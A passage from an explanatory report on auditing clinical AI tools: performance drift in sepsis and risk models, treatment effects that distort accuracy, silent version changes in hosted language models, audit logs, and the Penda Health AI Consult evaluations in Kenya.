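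Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest several reasons in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model used antibiotics as an input, although a doctor who prescribes antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. Its developers had compared it with non-clinical labels, and it didn't transfer well between hospitals. All of these problems existed at release, so the episode mainly shows the danger of relying on a developer's own validation.

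In 2022, Epic released a second version that each hospital can tune on its own past records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, while the first version ran silently on the same patients. The second version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the systems, and the first version's from 0.65 to 0.84. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the second version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first. By Epic's count in August 2025, 95 organisations used the second version and more than 100 still used the first.

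Dutta and colleagues calculated the second version's AUROC for each of 24 weeks in 2024 and found no drift. Clinicians could not see the scores, so their reactions could not have affected the result. But with about 240 sepsis cases a week, each weekly AUROC is uncertain by nearly 0.03 either way, so a small decline could have gone unnoticed. The weekly analysis also measured only how well the model separated patients with sepsis from the rest, not its calibration, which may deteriorate first.

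### Four systems that nobody modified

*Validation is not enough*, Georgy Kopanitsa's 2026 study of four deployed systems at one large healthcare organisation, provides the most detailed evidence that a frozen model keeps performing as it did. The organisation kept each model, its inputs and its thresholds unchanged for 18 to 24 months. System A predicted transfer to intensive care within 24 hours (1.24 million predictions), System B predicted sepsis (410,000), System C supported diagnosis in specialist outpatient clinics (96,000), and System D used CT and MR scans to predict bad outcomes within 30 days (68,000).

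Each cell below gives the result at validation, in the first six months of use, and afterwards.

| System | AUROC | Calibration slope (ideal 1) | Calibration intercept (ideal 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: intensive care transfer | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 0.02, −0.18, −0.36 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 0.01, −0.21, −0.41 |
| C: outpatient diagnosis | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | −0.01, −0.09, −0.17 |
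| D: outcome after scan | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 0.00, −0.08, −0.19 |

All four systems got worse on every measure. In the first six months, System A ranked patients almost as well as at validation, but its calibration slope had already fallen to 0.88, so its estimates were too extreme. The later intercept of −0.36 means the odds of a transfer were about 30% lower than predicted, if Kopanitsa calculated it in the usual way. A group of patients with a predicted risk of 10% would then have had a true risk of about 7%. A hospital that checked only the AUROC would have noticed little for months. For System D, though, the decline was more obvious in the AUROC, which fell by 0.07, the most of the four, while the slope stayed fairly close to 1.

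Two changes contribute to these declines. The move from a prepared validation dataset to live data happens once, at the start, and an audit of a live system already includes its effect. Auditors should therefore be more interested in what happened after the first six months, when System A's AUROC fell by a further 0.03 and its slope by a further 0.17. These later falls made up most of its decline.

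Kopanitsa then tested which changes accompanied the loss of calibration, using standardised coefficients, where zero means no association. For System A, the coefficient was −0.42 for missing inputs and −0.35 for delayed data, but only −0.05 for changes in patients' demographics. In Systems A and B, the inputs that increasingly went missing were mainly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes. In System D, the strongest association was with changes to the set of available inputs (−0.37). When Kopanitsa pooled the systems, leaving out one at a time, the data-quality measures explained an extra 21% to 28% of the variation in calibration, compared with 5% to 7% for the population measures.

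These associations don't prove that missing data caused the decline. Each system has at most 24 monthly figures, and any measure that rises steadily over two years will appear related to any that falls steadily. A reorganisation of the wards could also have both delayed the data and changed the care. A causal link is more plausible because the pooled model adjusted for time and the data problems tended to come before the loss of calibration.

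The study also has only one author and covers one organisation. The systems are anonymous, so outsiders can't check whether one had a known fault or whether other hospitals using it saw the same decline. The study excluded systems that their owners had retrained or adjusted, which may include some whose owners had spotted problems early. Even if the four were a random sample of deployed systems, a decline in all four would be compatible with only 40% of deployed systems declining.

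### Old notes and live notes

A sharp fall in a system's scores may have little to do with the passage of time. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, built a language-model system that looks for six side effects of immunotherapy in cancer patients' notes. They scored it with F1, which combines PPV and sensitivity into a single score with a maximum of 1. On 263 older test notes, its F1 for detecting current side effects was 0.92. They then ran the same system silently for three months in 2025 on 884 new notes, and its F1 was 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones.

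The two results are not quite comparable because the live figures combine detection with judgements about cause and certainty. But the scores for those judgements also fell. F1 for identifying whether the doctor blamed the immunotherapy dropped from at least 0.92 to 0.77. Gallifant and colleagues attribute the decline to different patients, new note templates and different writing habits.

The gap was between old and live notes, and the published figures do not show the system getting worse from May to July. Part of the gap could also come from F1, which falls when the side effect becomes rarer. A detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity has an F1 of 0.89 if 30% of notes describe the side effect, and 0.63 if only 5% do. The result is a good reason to audit live records instead of relying on a test set, but it does not show how quickly an audit of live records goes out of date.

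### Decay that is not decay

Successful treatment can make a correct warning look like a false alarm, and it can also make an unchanged system appear to get worse. Suppose a warning system flags 1,000 of 10,000 patients, and 300 of them would deteriorate under ordinary care. Staff act on the alerts and prevent 40% of these deteriorations, so 180 flagged patients still deteriorate.

| | Under ordinary care | With staff acting on alerts |
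|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 300 of 1,000 | 180 of 1,000 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 100 of 9,000 | 100 of 9,000 |
| PPV (precision) | 30% | 18% |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 64% |

The software finds at-risk patients just as well as before, and 120 people have avoided harm. An auditor who compared the two columns without knowing about the treatment might recommend switching the software off.

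The same thing can happen to a single measurement. In *The early warning paradox*, Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025) compared haemoglobin and age as predictors of death within 24 hours at King's College Hospital in London. Haemoglobin did no better than chance, and age did much better. They argue that low haemoglobin looks uninformative because doctors treat its causes, such as bleeding, but can't treat age. The comparison can't show how much treatment contributed to haemoglobin's poor result, but a hospital that stopped looking for severe anaemia because of that result would be making a serious mistake.

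Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a correction. Let *C* be the change in the overall rate of bad outcomes that the system caused, and *A* the share of patients it flagged. Then

PPV without the system's influence = observed PPV − *C* / *A*

In the example, deteriorations fell from 400 to 280 per 10,000 patients, so *C* is −1.2 percentage points. The system flagged 10% of patients, so the corrected PPV is 18% + 1.2%/0.10 = 30%.

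A real hospital doesn't know the 400, so it has to estimate *C* from the treatment. Suppose staff treated 200 of every 10,000 patients before the system arrived and 800 afterwards, and treatment lowers a patient's risk by 20 percentage points. Treating 600 more patients then prevents 120 deteriorations, which gives the right answer. If the hospital wrongly believed treatment lowered the risk by only 10 points, it would calculate a PPV of 24% and conclude the system had got worse.

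In simulations, the corrected figures closely matched the true ones. When the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points, the uncorrected positive predictive value was off by about 65% of its true value. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect, and that nobody can fully test whether hidden differences between treated and untreated patients have distorted that estimate. The method also assumes that the system influences care only through its alerts, and it handles only yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction per patient.

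Withholding the output from a random selection of patients would give a clearer answer, since nobody could react to it. The ethical objection grows once clinicians rely on the system, because patients whose output is withheld may get worse care. A much easier check is to count the bad outcomes among patients the system did not flag. Under the same assumption about alerts, successful treatment does not change that number, so a rise from 100 to 150 in the example would suggest a change in the patients or a real loss of accuracy.

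Treatment can also mask a real decline in a model's performance. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) warns that ignoring treatment can cause false alarms about a model that still performs well, and that too much trust in a model may delay the discovery that it has deteriorated. Clinicians' trust can also change over time, which further complicates monitoring.

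A steady score also does not prove that a system is safe or useful. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows mathematically that a model can harm a group of patients and still separate high-risk from low-risk patients as well as it did before. For example, if doctors withhold treatment because a model predicts that a patient will die, the patient's death makes the prediction look accurate. The paper also proves that a model well calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed patients' outcomes, and so is useless for deciding on treatment.

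Labels made by people can produce a similar loop. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* describes a deployed laboratory AI that influenced how staff classified samples. Those classifications later became its retraining data and affected how well its successor appeared to perform.

### How much of the measured drift is real?

Treatment could explain some of the decline in the four-system study, which did not model the effects of treatment. All four systems came to overestimate risk, as they would if staff were preventing the predicted events. Calibration also worsened most in the two acute-care systems, where staff had the best chance of preventing those events.

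The number of events suggests that prevention was not the whole explanation. If System A's predictions had stayed the same on average, the fall in its intercept from −0.18 to −0.36 would mean that intensive care transfers fell from about 9% of cases to 7.6%. Kopanitsa reports transfer rates of 8.7% to 9.1%. If that range covers the whole period of use, the average prediction must have risen. Sicker patients and successful treatment could together produce this pattern, but so could missing and late data.

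Better evidence comes from models whose predictions no clinician saw, because treatment cannot have responded to them.

- *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* took a model trained on emergency patients from 2016 and 2017 and ran it on records from 2018 to 2023. Its average AUROC was 0.875, slightly higher than the 0.860 in training, but its average error in predicting the number of beds needed each day rose from 0.04 to 7.42. The first figure is flattering because it comes from the training data. Most of the deterioration came between 2020 and 2022, during the pandemic.
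- *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* froze a model of severe tooth loss in 2016 and tested it on American health surveys up to 2024. The AUROC fell only from 0.864 to 0.850, but by the end the model predicted about 27% more cases than occurred.
- *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* compared a frozen model with a version retrained every week. The average gap between predicted and observed risk was 0.052 for the frozen model and 0.031 for the retrained one.

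Calibration can therefore deteriorate for reasons unrelated to treatment, while a model's ability to rank patients often lasts for years. Zhou and colleagues also found fairly stable AUROCs over several years for intensive care deaths, chest X-ray findings and deaths among people waiting for a liver transplant. They caution that the intensive care and X-ray records gave only a three-year range for each date, which could have smoothed out sudden changes.

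Auditors can therefore probably rely on some results for longer than others. A finding that a system ranks patients well may still be roughly right two years later. By then, a PPV, an alert rate or a finding that about 10% of patients given a "10% risk" have the outcome deserves much less trust. None of these studies followed a language model's written advice over time, so there is no comparable evidence about how long a figure like the Kenyan audit's 7.8% would hold, even if nobody replaced the tool.

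### What a snapshot can still detect

A closed set of records can contain evidence of drift if it keeps at least the month of each case. If the Kenyan audit's 1,469 consultations were spread evenly over three months, each month had about 490, and a monthly rate near 7.8% would have a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points. Comparing July with September would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 7.8% to about 13%. This test is crude, but it can use the labels the reviewers have already assigned.

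A second snapshot gives a better test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in the error rate from *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, auditors need about this many labelled records in each snapshot:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

To detect a rise from 5% to 8%, auditors need about 1,060 records in each snapshot, or 2,120 altogether. With a design effect of 2, they need twice as many.

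With only 300 records in each snapshot, auditors would have about a one in three chance of detecting that rise, so a finding of "no significant change" would be almost no evidence that performance had lasted. Auditors who want to show that it has lasted should report the confidence interval for the difference. If both snapshots had 1,060 records and an error rate of 5%, the interval would run from about −1.9 to +1.9 percentage points, and auditors could reasonably rule out a rise of 2 points or more.

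The two snapshots must also be scored the same way. At Emory Healthcare, one of the four health systems that tested the second version of Epic's model, the AUROC was 0.90 when Wong and colleagues scored each hospital visit once, and 0.76 when they scored every prediction by whether the patient developed sepsis at any later point in the stay. If a new analyst scored the second snapshot differently from the first, the apparent decline could be far larger than any in the four-system study.

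Reviewers' standards can also drift, and a second panel may be stricter than the first. Auditors can check for this by mixing a few hundred old cases with the new ones, in random order and without dates, and having the same doctors rate them all. If the doctors rate the old cases more harshly than the first panel did, the standard has changed. If a guideline changed between the two reviews, reviewers need to know which version to apply.

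Auditors should also record how complete the inputs were and how promptly they arrived, for every case in the snapshot, not only the labelled ones. For a risk score, this means how often each input was missing when the model ran and how long it took to arrive. For a tool like AI Consult, it could mean the length of the clinician's note and whether it included vital signs. A computer can check both in all 36,670 consultations without a doctor reading any. If vital signs were missing from 5% of notes during the audit and are missing from 20% now, then even before anyone labels a new case, the hospital has a reason to repeat the audit.

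### How long does a result stay valid?

Nobody has a well-supported answer to whether a frozen model keeps performing as it did. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* reviewed ten studies that used one children's intensive care database covering 2010 to 2018. None had trained a model on earlier years and tested it on later ones, and the review concluded that they gave no basis for estimating how soon a model would need recalibrating. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, found plenty of evidence that models can deteriorate but no settled standard for how often to check them or when to act. De-identification adds to the problem because it often removes the dates. Zhou and colleagues found that none of the 23 papers at a 2022 conference on machine learning in health had evaluated performance over time.

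To settle the question, researchers would need to follow several dozen frozen systems at different hospitals, chosen before anyone knew how they would perform. Each hospital would set a maximum tolerable error rate in advance, then repeat the same audit at fixed intervals. The result would be the share of systems still within their limits after six months, a year and two years. Fifty systems would give a useful but rough estimate. If ten had exceeded their limits after six months, the 95% interval for the failure rate would run from 10% to 34%.

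Few hospitals would keep an outdated model in use for two years just to see whether it fails, but they could run it silently after replacing it, as the four health systems did with Epic's first sepsis model. Its outputs would no longer influence care directly, although treatment prompted by the new version could still prevent some of the events the old one predicted.

Labeling the records would be a more serious obstacle for written advice. Auditing fifty systems at the start and again after a year, with 1,060 records each time, would take 106,000 expert reviews, about 70 times the number of consultations the Kenyan panel read. A study of risk scores could use laboratory results and recorded outcomes instead, so it is much more likely to happen first.

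Any fixed expiry date for an audit is currently a guess. Publishing the conditions under which the result holds would be more useful. These include the mix of patients, the share of missing inputs, the usual delay in the data and the guidelines in force. A hospital can check most of these every month with little effort, and repeat the audit when one of them moves outside the range the auditors saw.

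## Whether the audited version is the version in use

An audit's result can also go out of date when somebody updates the software. The hospital may not notice, because many updates don't change the product's name.

### What has to stay the same

A version is frozen only if everything that could alter the advice or how clinicians receive it stays the same, which includes much more than the model.

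| Part of the system | Example of a change that creates a new version |
|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | The vendor retrains the model |
| System prompt | Someone adds an instruction or an example |
| Retrieval sources (documents the software looks up and passes to the model) | A new edition of a guideline replaces the old one |
| Thresholds | An alert sounds at a 10% risk instead of 50% |
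| Sampling settings | A higher temperature makes the replies more varied |
| Input pipeline | The software stops sending vital signs |
| Screen design | Advice pops up instead of waiting behind a button |

In version 2 of AI Consult, the threshold for a red alert is part of the prompt. Korom and colleagues report that Penda set the threshold with written definitions and examples, then relaxed it because early tests produced too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history. Penda also added a green tick to the screen for cases where the model flagged nothing, because clinicians who saw a blank screen had waited in case an alert was coming. A log that recorded only the model's name would show neither change.

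Temperature affects how a language model chooses each word. The model gives every candidate word *i* a score *z*ᵢ, and the temperature *T* turns the scores into probabilities:

*P*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

Suppose one word has a 60% chance of being chosen at a temperature of 1, and the only alternative has a 40% chance. At 0.1, the temperature Agweyu and colleagues report for their trial of version 2, the alternative's chance falls below 2%.

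Changes to the input pipeline are easy to overlook. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that on 25 September the company fixed a bug in how its models GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna received images. The models kept their names, and OpenAI advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. An audit of image readings from the three days between the models' release and the fix would describe a worse system than the one in use afterward.

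### Why hosted models are hard to identify

AI Consult uses a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers. The clinic's software requests the model by name. Some names refer to a single dated release, while others are aliases that the provider can point to a newer model.

On 30 September 2024, the last day of the Kenyan audit period, OpenAI's *Reminder* (2024) told customers that the alias "gpt-4o" would switch from the May 2024 release to the August one in two days, unless they specified the older release by date. The article on the audit calls the model only GPT-4o. If Penda's software used the alias, the clinics began using a different model from the audited one two days after the audit period ended.

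The trial report names the model as "GPT-4o (May 2025 release)", but the dated GPT-4o releases on OpenAI's retirement lists are from May, August and November 2024. The date may be a mistake for May 2024, or it may be when the researchers set up the software.

Sometimes researchers can't identify the model they tested. Seki, Kashima and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility of Mandibular Cortical Index Classification Among Dental Examiners*, asked NotebookLM, a Google tool for analysing documents, to grade the condition of the jawbone on 100 dental X-rays. They repeated the test at least two weeks later and got the same grade for 99 of the 100. But Google had not disclosed which model the tool used, and the researchers had not kept the exact times or the tool's raw replies. The matching grades suggest that nothing important changed between the sessions, but nobody can use them to identify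 the model or to tell whether the NotebookLM available today would also agree poorly with dentists.

Even asking for a fixed model doesn't guarantee getting one. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 hosted model services from ten providers. They recorded the probabilities each model gave to the most likely first words (or parts of words) of its reply and looked for lasting shifts in the averages. In just over four months, they found 37 suspected changes at seven providers. None of the 19 OpenAI services they tracked showed a change, but GPT-4o as supplied by Microsoft's Azure did.

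Each service changed an average of 0.86 times per year. If changes came at random at that rate, a three-month audit would have about a one-in-five chance of including one. The method can't distinguish a new model from new server software, and the two providers that answered the researchers' questions declined to give details.

It also works only if the provider reveals the probabilities. OpenAI doesn't reveal them for GPT-6 Astra or let customers set its temperature, so a clinic that moved AI Consult to Astra could not keep the temperature at 0.1. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a check that needs only the text of the replies and is meant to catch a provider that quietly sends some requests to a cheaper model. The check allows for ordinary differences in settings, then counts the replies that the advertised model would have been very unlikely to produce.

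### What a log has to hold

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital that uses software to draft visit notes. Months after the software is introduced, the safety office notices that doctors have been slow to follow up abnormal test results. To find out whether the software contributed, the office needs to know which version and prompt were in use at each visit, but that information is scattered across vendor documents, configuration files and emails.

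They propose a single chronological record of every change and every decision to allow it. The record would include the model version, prompt template, sampling settings and retrieval setup, as well as who had access and who approved the release. Access matters because it can change by mistake. In the trial of version 2, a configuration error briefly gave the tool to some clinicians in the control group, and Agweyu and colleagues counted 45 protocol violations as a result.

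Each log entry contains a cryptographic fingerprint calculated from its own contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone later alters entry 500, its fingerprint will no longer match its contents, and an auditor who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate every later fingerprint too, so an outside body should hold a copy of a recent fingerprint. The chain also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded.

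For a snapshot audit, the hospital needs a log entry for each output as well as each change. Each output's entry should hold the exact time, the full input and reply, any documents the software retrieved, and the model identifier that the provider returned, which may be more specific than the name the hospital requested. Ojewale and colleagues suggest protecting privacy by keeping only fingerprints and redacted summaries in the main log, with links to fuller records under tighter control. Auditors will need the fuller records to judge whether a reply was harmful, because a fingerprint can only show that the reply is unaltered.

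A hospital's log can't prove what ran on the provider's computers. The best available evidence is a signed statement from the provider, which Ojewale and colleagues would link to the entries in the hospital's log. The provider could be mistaken or dishonest, but it would at least be accountable for a specific claim.

### What a replay can and cannot reproduce

When the logged outputs are missing, rerunning the model on stored inputs costs little. The 1,469 replies in the Kenyan audit cost $7.81 to generate, so replaying all 36,670 consultations at the same rate would cost about $195. Auditors can also use a replay to test a new prompt or model without involving patients.

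The replies in a replay will not be identical to the originals. Chauvin and colleagues explain that a hosted model's calculations can shift slightly depending on which other requests the server is handling and which chips it uses. A replay may therefore omit a harmful sentence that a clinician read. This matters little when auditors estimate a rate across 1,000 cases, but it makes a replay poor evidence about a single incident.

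Replaying a finished record can also make the tool's task too easy, because if a clinician corrected a diagnosis on the tool's advice, the note already contains the correction. In Penda's 2025 rollout, the field for the patient's main complaint was missing from the study's data after 9 April. Anyone replaying those visits would have to find out whether the live model was also running without that field.

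The audited model may also no longer be available. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the May 2024 release of GPT-4o. If the Kenyan audit examined that release, outsiders cannot rerun it through ordinary access after that date, although OpenAI says some customers may be able to arrange continued access. A hospital that stores an open-weight model on its own computers avoids this problem.

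Above all, a replay has no user, so it can't show how clinicians respond to the tool, which depends on things that no stored input contains, such as training and the speed of the reply. Korom and colleagues report that in the first month of the rollout, clinicians with the tool left red alerts unresolved only slightly less often than clinicians without it, whose alerts the software logged but didn't display. Penda judged most of the alerts good, so it began coaching clinicians and showing them how they compared with colleagues, and the rate of unresolved alerts fell substantially. It had also sped up the software, because replies were arriving too late to be useful.

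Version 2 is also harder to replay because it runs several times in each visit. A clinician who acts on an alert edits the note, and the edited note becomes the next input. Auditors can replay a visit with a new model only until its advice differs from the original model's, because after that they don't know what the clinician would have typed.

### An update that lowered calcium scores

Doctors use the amount of calcium in the heart's arteries to estimate the risk of heart disease. University Hospitals Cleveland Medical Center had software that calculated a calcium score from chest CT scans taken for lung cancer screening. The vendor then replaced version 1.3 with version 1.4 throughout the hospital system, promising "enhanced diagnostic performance" and better detection of stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open.

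Carey, in *Opportunistic screening leads to AI performance discovery*, reports findings the hospital's researchers presented at the 2025 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). They ran both versions on scans from 110 patients. Version 1.4 found eight of the ten known stents, while version 1.3 found none. But in patients without stents, the average calcium score fell from 452.7 to 288.5, a drop of 36%. Eighteen patients moved from moderate to minimal risk, and one moved from severe to minimal.

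Radiologists preferred version 1.3 in most cases, and the hospital stopped relying on the new scores. The comparison doesn't prove that the old scores were right, since it tested the versions only against each other and radiologists' preferences. A stricter study would also have compared the scores with dedicated heart scans. But the same patient can't be at both moderate and minimal risk, so at least one version gave doctors misleading scores for some patients. An audit of version 1.3 would not have revealed this.

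The vendor made the update under a predetermined change control plan. Normally, a manufacturer must make a new submission to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In the plan, the manufacturer lists its intended changes, describes how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission.

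Such plans let manufacturers correct faults sooner, which benefits patients, but the FDA reviews the method for making an update instead of the finished update. A new version can pass every test in the plan and still do worse on one hospital's scanners. Hospitals therefore need advance notice, a period in which they can run both versions, and a way to return to the old one. In Cleveland, returning to version 1.3 was not automatic, and the researchers were still discussing with the vendor what to do.

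AI Consult had even less outside control over updates. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that version 2 fell outside its remit.

### Results for a version that clinics had replaced

The Kenyan audit shows how far publication can fall behind the software.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | Clinicians use version 1 in the audited consultations |
| 30 January 2025 | Penda starts to roll out version 2 and advertises for doctors to review version 1 |
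| 22 April to 16 July 2025 | The trial of version 2 enrols patients |
| 10 March 2026 | The audit of version 1 appears |
| 26 June 2026 | The trial of version 2 appears |

Penda began looking for reviewers on the same day it started to replace the version they would review. The audit appeared more than 17 months after the last consultation it covered.

Some of the audit's findings are still useful. A developer can check whether version 2 misreads "FGC" by giving it a few dozen notes that contain the abbreviation. The 7.8% rate of harmful advice doesn't carry over, because version 2 has a different prompt, with a summary of clinical guidelines and examples of good responses. The finding that clinicians usually changed nothing doesn't carry over either, because version 2 makes them acknowledge red alerts before continuing.

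Auditors can avoid much of the delay by writing the rubric and training the reviewers before the audit period ends, and by giving the clinics a preliminary result months before journal publication. Penda's own early check of 100 cases was crude, but it came soon enough to influence the design of version 2.

### Running both versions on the same records

A hospital can update an old result by running the old and new versions on the same records. OpenAI similarly advises customers who have to change models to compare the outputs, speed and cost of the two before switching. Customers may have little time to do this. OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but on 14 October 2026 it announced that the last two dated releases of GPT-4o would shut down three months later, on 14 January 2027.

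Suppose reviewers judge both versions on 1,000 records, without knowing which version wrote which reply.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

The error rate has fallen from 10% to 7%. McNemar's test asks whether chance could explain the improvement, using only the 90 records on which the versions differ. If *b* is the number of old errors that the new version fixed and *c* is the number of new ones, the statistic is

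(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (60 − 30)² / 90 = 10

A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and if the versions were equally good, a value of 10 or more would occur less than 0.2% of the time. The 95% interval for the improvement is about 1.1 to 4.9 percentage points. Auditors who tested each version on separate records would need about 1,740 records per version for the same precision, because one sample could contain harder cases than the other.

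The test counts every error equally, so somebody still has to read the 30 new ones, which takes little time compared with reviewing 1,000 records. If the new version fixed 60 slightly wrong doses but now misses meningitis in three children, the hospital should keep the old version or find a way to prevent those misses. The calcium software shows why a single measure isn't enough. On stents alone, version 1.4 fixed eight errors and introduced none, which is significant even in such a small sample (*p* = 0.008 by the exact form of the test).

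With language models, some of the differences will come from chance variation between runs. Auditors can measure this by running the old version twice. If its two runs disagree on 50 records, 25 in each direction, many of the 30 "new" errors are probably ones the old version would also have made in another run.

If experts have recorded whether each scan shows a tumour, those labels can be used to test any later version of the system. When a system gives written advice, someone has to review the advice from each new version, because it may contain a mistake that the old version never made.

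### Tuning a system to the snapshot

A snapshot becomes less trustworthy the more often developers use it. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on the same 1,000 records, and every prompt has a true error rate of 8%. If the prompts' errors are unrelated, luck alone will give the best of the 20 a measured error rate of about 6.4% on average. The effect is smaller if the prompts tend to fail on the same cases, but the best prompt's measured error rate will still usually be too low. McNemar's test doesn't correct for this, because it is valid only if nobody chose the new version for its score on those records.

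Developers can also fix the particular errors they have seen without fixing the underlying weakness. Adding "FGC means fair general condition" to AI Consult's prompt should correct the errors caused by that abbreviation and lower the error rate on the old snapshot, but the model might still misread the next abbreviation a clinician invents. Public snapshots carry an extra risk, because a later model may have trained on them.

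The simplest protection is to divide the records before anyone starts tuning. Developers can use one part as often as they like, while someone outside the team keeps the other and scores only the final version on it. If the developers change the system after seeing that score, the second part is no longer independent, and they need new records. The old records are still worth running before every release to check that fixed faults haven't come back, but the published error rate should come from records that didn't influence the tuning.

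## Whether good ratings mean that patients do better

A hospital can audit the exact version it uses, on a fair sample and with careful reviewers, and still not know whether the software makes its patients healthier.

NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old boy whom Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, saw for a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold. AI Consult flagged his high heart rate, so she listened to his chest and heard signs of a heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed. Njeri says that on any other day the boy "would have just gone home". A reviewer would rightly rate that advice highly, but the record can't show whether she would have listened to his heart without it, or whether his parents would have brought him back a week later.

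### The missing comparison

The tool's effect on a patient is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0), the outcome with the tool minus the outcome without it, but an audit contains only *Y*(1). Suppose we could see both outcomes for 1,000 patients.

| | Treatment fails with the tool | Treatment works with the tool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment fails without the tool | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Treatment works without the tool | 5 | 970 | 975 |
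| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

An audit can supply only the bottom row, where treatment fails for 20 patients with the tool. A randomised trial also estimates the right-hand column, where treatment fails for 25 without it, which gives an average effect of five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. Even a trial cannot show that the tool rescued ten people and harmed five, because that would require knowing each patient's outcome both with and without the tool. Reviewers who decide that a reply was harmful, or that it removed a risk, are in effect guessing at the four inner cells.

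A randomised trial assigns the tool by chance, so the outcomes of patients treated without it show, on average, what would have happened to the other patients without it. Researchers often randomise clinicians instead of patients, because a clinician who has learned something from the tool can't forget it when treating a patient without it. But then all of a careless clinician's patients end up in the same group, so the trial needs more patients. Clinicians who work in the same building can also tell each other what they have learned from the tool.

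Measuring accuracy more carefully doesn't supply the missing column. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* describes a hypothetical hospital that used to give radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients but decides to give it only to those who a model predicts will live longest. The model predicts short survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but these tumours respond best to radiotherapy.

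As an invented example, suppose the hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours, of whom 70 survive for six months with or without treatment. It has another 100 with fast-growing tumours, of whom 40 survive with treatment and 25 without. Once doctors follow the model and stop treating the fast-growing tumours, 15 more patients die within six months. The model's AUROC rises from 0.65 to 0.73 because the two groups' survival now differs more, so an auditor who looked only at accuracy would report an improvement.

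### The 2025 roll-out of AI Consult

Penda Health has now compared clinicians with and without AI Consult twice, both times using version 2 of the tool, which ran on GPT-4o. In the first comparison, from 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues, who work for Penda, Nairobi County and OpenAI, report 39,849 visits handled by 106 clinicians, though their two groups add up to 39,579 visits. OpenAI makes the model, paid for the study, helped analyse it and chose the doctors who rated the records.

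Those 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool or that the study was about AI. The table shows the results from 1 March, after clinicians had a month to get used to the software.

| Type of error | Relative reduction with the tool | 95% interval | Visits needed to avert one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 22–41% | 11 |
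| Choice of tests | 10% | 1–19% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7–24% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 7–18% | 14 |

The last row implies that the raters found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Far fewer patients reported trouble. When Penda phoned them eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the rest. Chance could easily explain the difference (*p* = 0.23), and only about 39% of patients answered.

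Some of the improvement in the ratings may come from better notes instead of better care. By the end of the study, the typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it, and raters saw only the notes. If a clinician had always asked about allergies but started writing down the answer only when the software required it, the raters would have counted one fewer error.

The estimated benefit was larger when language models rated the same kind of records. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% for the doctors' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest that this may be due to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. Clinicians with the tool had spent weeks revising their notes until a language model no longer flagged problems.

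However, the doctors often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). If their mistakes were unrelated to which group a visit came from, those mistakes would have made the difference between the groups look smaller than it was.

### The 2026 randomised trial

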